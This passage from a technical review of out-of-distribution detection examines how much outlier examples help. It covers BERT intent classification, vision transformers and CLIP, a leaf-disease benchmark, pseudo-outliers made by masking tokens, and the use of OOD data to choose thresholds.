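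BERT's low recall seems to be due more to a lack of variety in its out-of-scope training queries than to their rarity. With only 100 of them against 15,000 supported queries, the classifier could learn that the extra class is rare. But halving the number of supported queries, which doubles the out-of-scope share, raised recall only to 40.9%, and adding 150 new out-of-scope queries helped far more. The extra class needs varied examples because it has to cover everything outside the supported intents, each of which covers one narrow topic.

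Adding Wikipedia sentences as negative examples did not reliably improve detection. Larson and colleagues also trained one classifier to decide whether a query was in scope and a second to then choose the intent. Trained on 250 out-of-scope queries and 1,000 supported ones, the BERT version caught 46.5% of out-of-scope queries. Trained on all the supported queries, with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences added as negatives, it caught 40.4%. Some simpler models improved with the Wikipedia sentences, but none caught more than 40%.

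These figures show that a small, realistic sample of negatives is no substitute for a good score. Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained only on the supported intents, caught about 93% of out-of-scope queries with the Mahalanobis distance while wrongly flagging 5% of supported ones. Negatives may still be useful for intent detection, since a detector trained with them might catch many more queries at a different threshold.

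### A handful of the right examples

Negatives can help much more when they belong to the same classes as the inputs the detector will receive. The clearest evidence comes from images. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took a vision transformer pretrained on a large labelled collection of photographs, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, and measured how well it detected CIFAR-10 images.

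To use a few known outliers, they kept the transformer fixed and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings, with the 100 known classes and the ten outlier classes as outputs. They used the summed probability of the known classes as the confidence score. They repeated the outliers during training to roughly balance the classes. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

| CIFAR-10 images per class | Transformer not fine-tuned | Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
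| --- | --- | --- |
| None (Mahalanobis distance) | – | 96.2 |
| 1 | 88.7 | 98.7 |
| 10 | 95.7 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 97.7 | 99.7 |

Using ten outlier images, one per class, removed about two thirds of the ranking errors that remained with the Mahalanobis distance. Hendrycks and colleagues had gained little on the same pair of datasets from a vast collection of web photographs, although their network was also much weaker. Fine-tuning on familiar images made the few outliers more useful, probably because it had already grouped each known class into a compact cluster.

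Fort and colleagues also tried a form of exposure that needs no outlier images. CLIP, a model pretrained on images with their captions, can compare an image with a list of class names. Given only the CIFAR-100 names, it detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 69.5%. When the list also included the CIFAR-10 names, the AUROC rose to 94.7%. The added names indicated which of CLIP's existing visual features mattered, without giving it new ones. ID examples alone cannot supply this information, as expected from the theory.

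The training outliers in these tests always came from the same classes as the test images, so the results show that a detector can learn to recognise more examples of a known kind of outlier. A bank that has collected ten pension questions could probably detect the next one, but its detector might miss the first question about mortgages. Fort and colleagues suggest adding outliers to the training data as they are found while the system is in use, which would help the bank detect later mortgage questions.

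### A comparison from 2026

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared several levels of access to outliers on one task, classifying photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The network was a ResNet-18, a small image model, not a transformer. The training outliers were 1,600 varied photographs from ImageNet-O, and the OOD test images showed cars, textures and flowers. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

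| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | None | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| A separate yes-or-no output for each class | None | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 1,600 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 1,600 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| An extra class for outliers | 1,600 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Energy fine-tuning trains the network to give outliers a high energy and familiar images a low one. Every method that used outliers had a higher AUROC than both methods without them, even though the test images came from other datasets. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Replacing the softmax with separate outputs, which requires no outliers, recovered most of what outlier exposure gained on flowers. Distance to the five nearest neighbours in the original network, also without outliers, reached 81% there,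 almost the same as outlier exposure. (The text of the paper gives 58% for MSP on flowers, which conflicts with the 41.5% in its table of results.)

Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound because it uses labelled outliers, but outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images and also treated them as outliers during training. The network with the extra class started from the original pretrained weights, while the other two started from the finished leaf classifier, which may explain some of the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues had found classifiers with a reject class less competitive, so the best way to use outliers remains unclear.

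### Outliers made from familiar text

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, repeat the objection that no collection covers every kind of OOD text. They add that a classifier may learn only trivial differences from outliers that are far from the familiar texts. They instead make outliers by damaging familiar texts.

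One method first fine-tunes a transformer on the known classes and records the largest Mahalanobis distance of any training text. It then masks each training text's tokens one at a time, starting with those that receive the most attention from the start token, and stops when the text's distance exceeds the recorded maximum. "I lost my card" might become "I [blank] my [blank]", which still looks like a message to a bank but no longer expresses an intent. During a second round of training, the method fills the blanks with random words.

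The second round uses the margin loss of Zhou and colleagues and treats the damaged texts as one more class to separate from the others. That loss already uses the known classes as stand-ins for unfamiliar text, so it is the natural baseline for judging what the damaged texts add. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance in RoBERTa-base, with FAR95 in brackets.

| ID and OOD data | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Margin loss with pseudo-outliers |
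| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLINC150, out-of-scope queries | 97.6 (12.7) | 97.6 (11.2) | 97.7 (12.3) |
| CLINC150 with half the training data | 96.8 (17.6) | 97.4 (13.9) | 97.5 (12.1) |
| Five news topics, other topics | 79.8 (68.7) | 80.2 (66.2) | 81.8 (65.5) |
| SST-2, Yelp | 64.6 (93.5) | 90.2 (60.2) | 92.8 (36.8) |
| Yelp, SST-2 | 91.0 (51.7) | 97.1 (17.1) | 97.6 (15.1) |
| IMDB, edited IMDB | 60.5 (94.0) | 60.5 (93.4) | 61.2 (93.8) |

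The pseudo-outliers made a large difference on only one pair, SST-2 and Yelp, where most of the gain in AUROC had already come from the margin loss. Surprisingly, they helped most with a background shift. They are made by removing the words that express the class and leaving the style intact, which should prepare a network for unknown intents, but the improvement on CLINC150 and the news topics was small.

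The last row is a doubtful test of OOD detection. Its OOD texts are IMDB reviews that people edited to reverse their sentiment, which Kim and colleagues call a semantic shift. An edited review is still either positive or negative, so it belongs to a known class, and a detector may be right to accept it.

Kim and colleagues also tested pseudo-outliers farther from the familiar texts and found that detection got worse. When they trained the classifier to give every class equal probability on the damaged texts, as in outlier exposure, the AUROC on Yelp reviews was 85.7% instead of 92.8%. Detection therefore depends on how the network uses the outliers as well as where they come from.

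The method counts as training on ID data alone, because every damaged text is made from a familiar one and the stopping rule uses only distances computed from familiar texts. The random words come from RoBERTa's vocabulary, which any user of the model already has. But the method also assumes, without support from the examples, that unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones without their most important words. Neither "Unfreeze my card" nor a formal letter about a lost card fits that description.

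### OOD examples outside the training set

Developers can also use OOD examples to choose a threshold, a setting or a checkpoint without training on them. Larson and colleagues chose BERT's confidence threshold this way, so its recall of 52.3% depends on OOD examples as well as ID data. Choosing a setting or checkpoint this way also affects AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

The choice between versions of a detection method can matter a great deal. Which of BLOOD's two versions worked better depended on the dataset, and someone with a few OOD texts could pick the better one each time.

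Kim and colleagues say they gave this advantage to three of the earlier methods in their comparison, reporting ODIN, ReAct and DICE with the settings that worked best on each test pair. This makes the comparison harder for their own method, but a developer without OOD texts should expect worse results from those three than the published figures.

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019) say in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that their method works "without requiring access to OOD samples", but it trains on an auxiliary set of outliers. They appear to mean that it needs no samples from the OOD sources used in the test. That is a reasonable standard for outlier exposure, but a much weaker claim than saying the method trains only on familiar examples.

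Fort and colleagues describe fine-tuning a BERT model on in-distribution DNA to recognise ten kinds of bacteria. Using Mahalanobis distance, the model detected other kinds with an AUROC of 77.5%. However, they had also added unlabelled validation sequences to the pretraining data and used OOD validation sequences to select the checkpoint. The OOD validation sequences came from 60 kinds of bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, and the OOD test sequences came from 60 others discovered later. The result therefore shows how well the model detects new kinds when its developer already has examples of other unfamiliar kinds. A bank could copy this design by choosing its detector's settings on last year's unsupported requests and testing it on kinds of request that first appeared this year.
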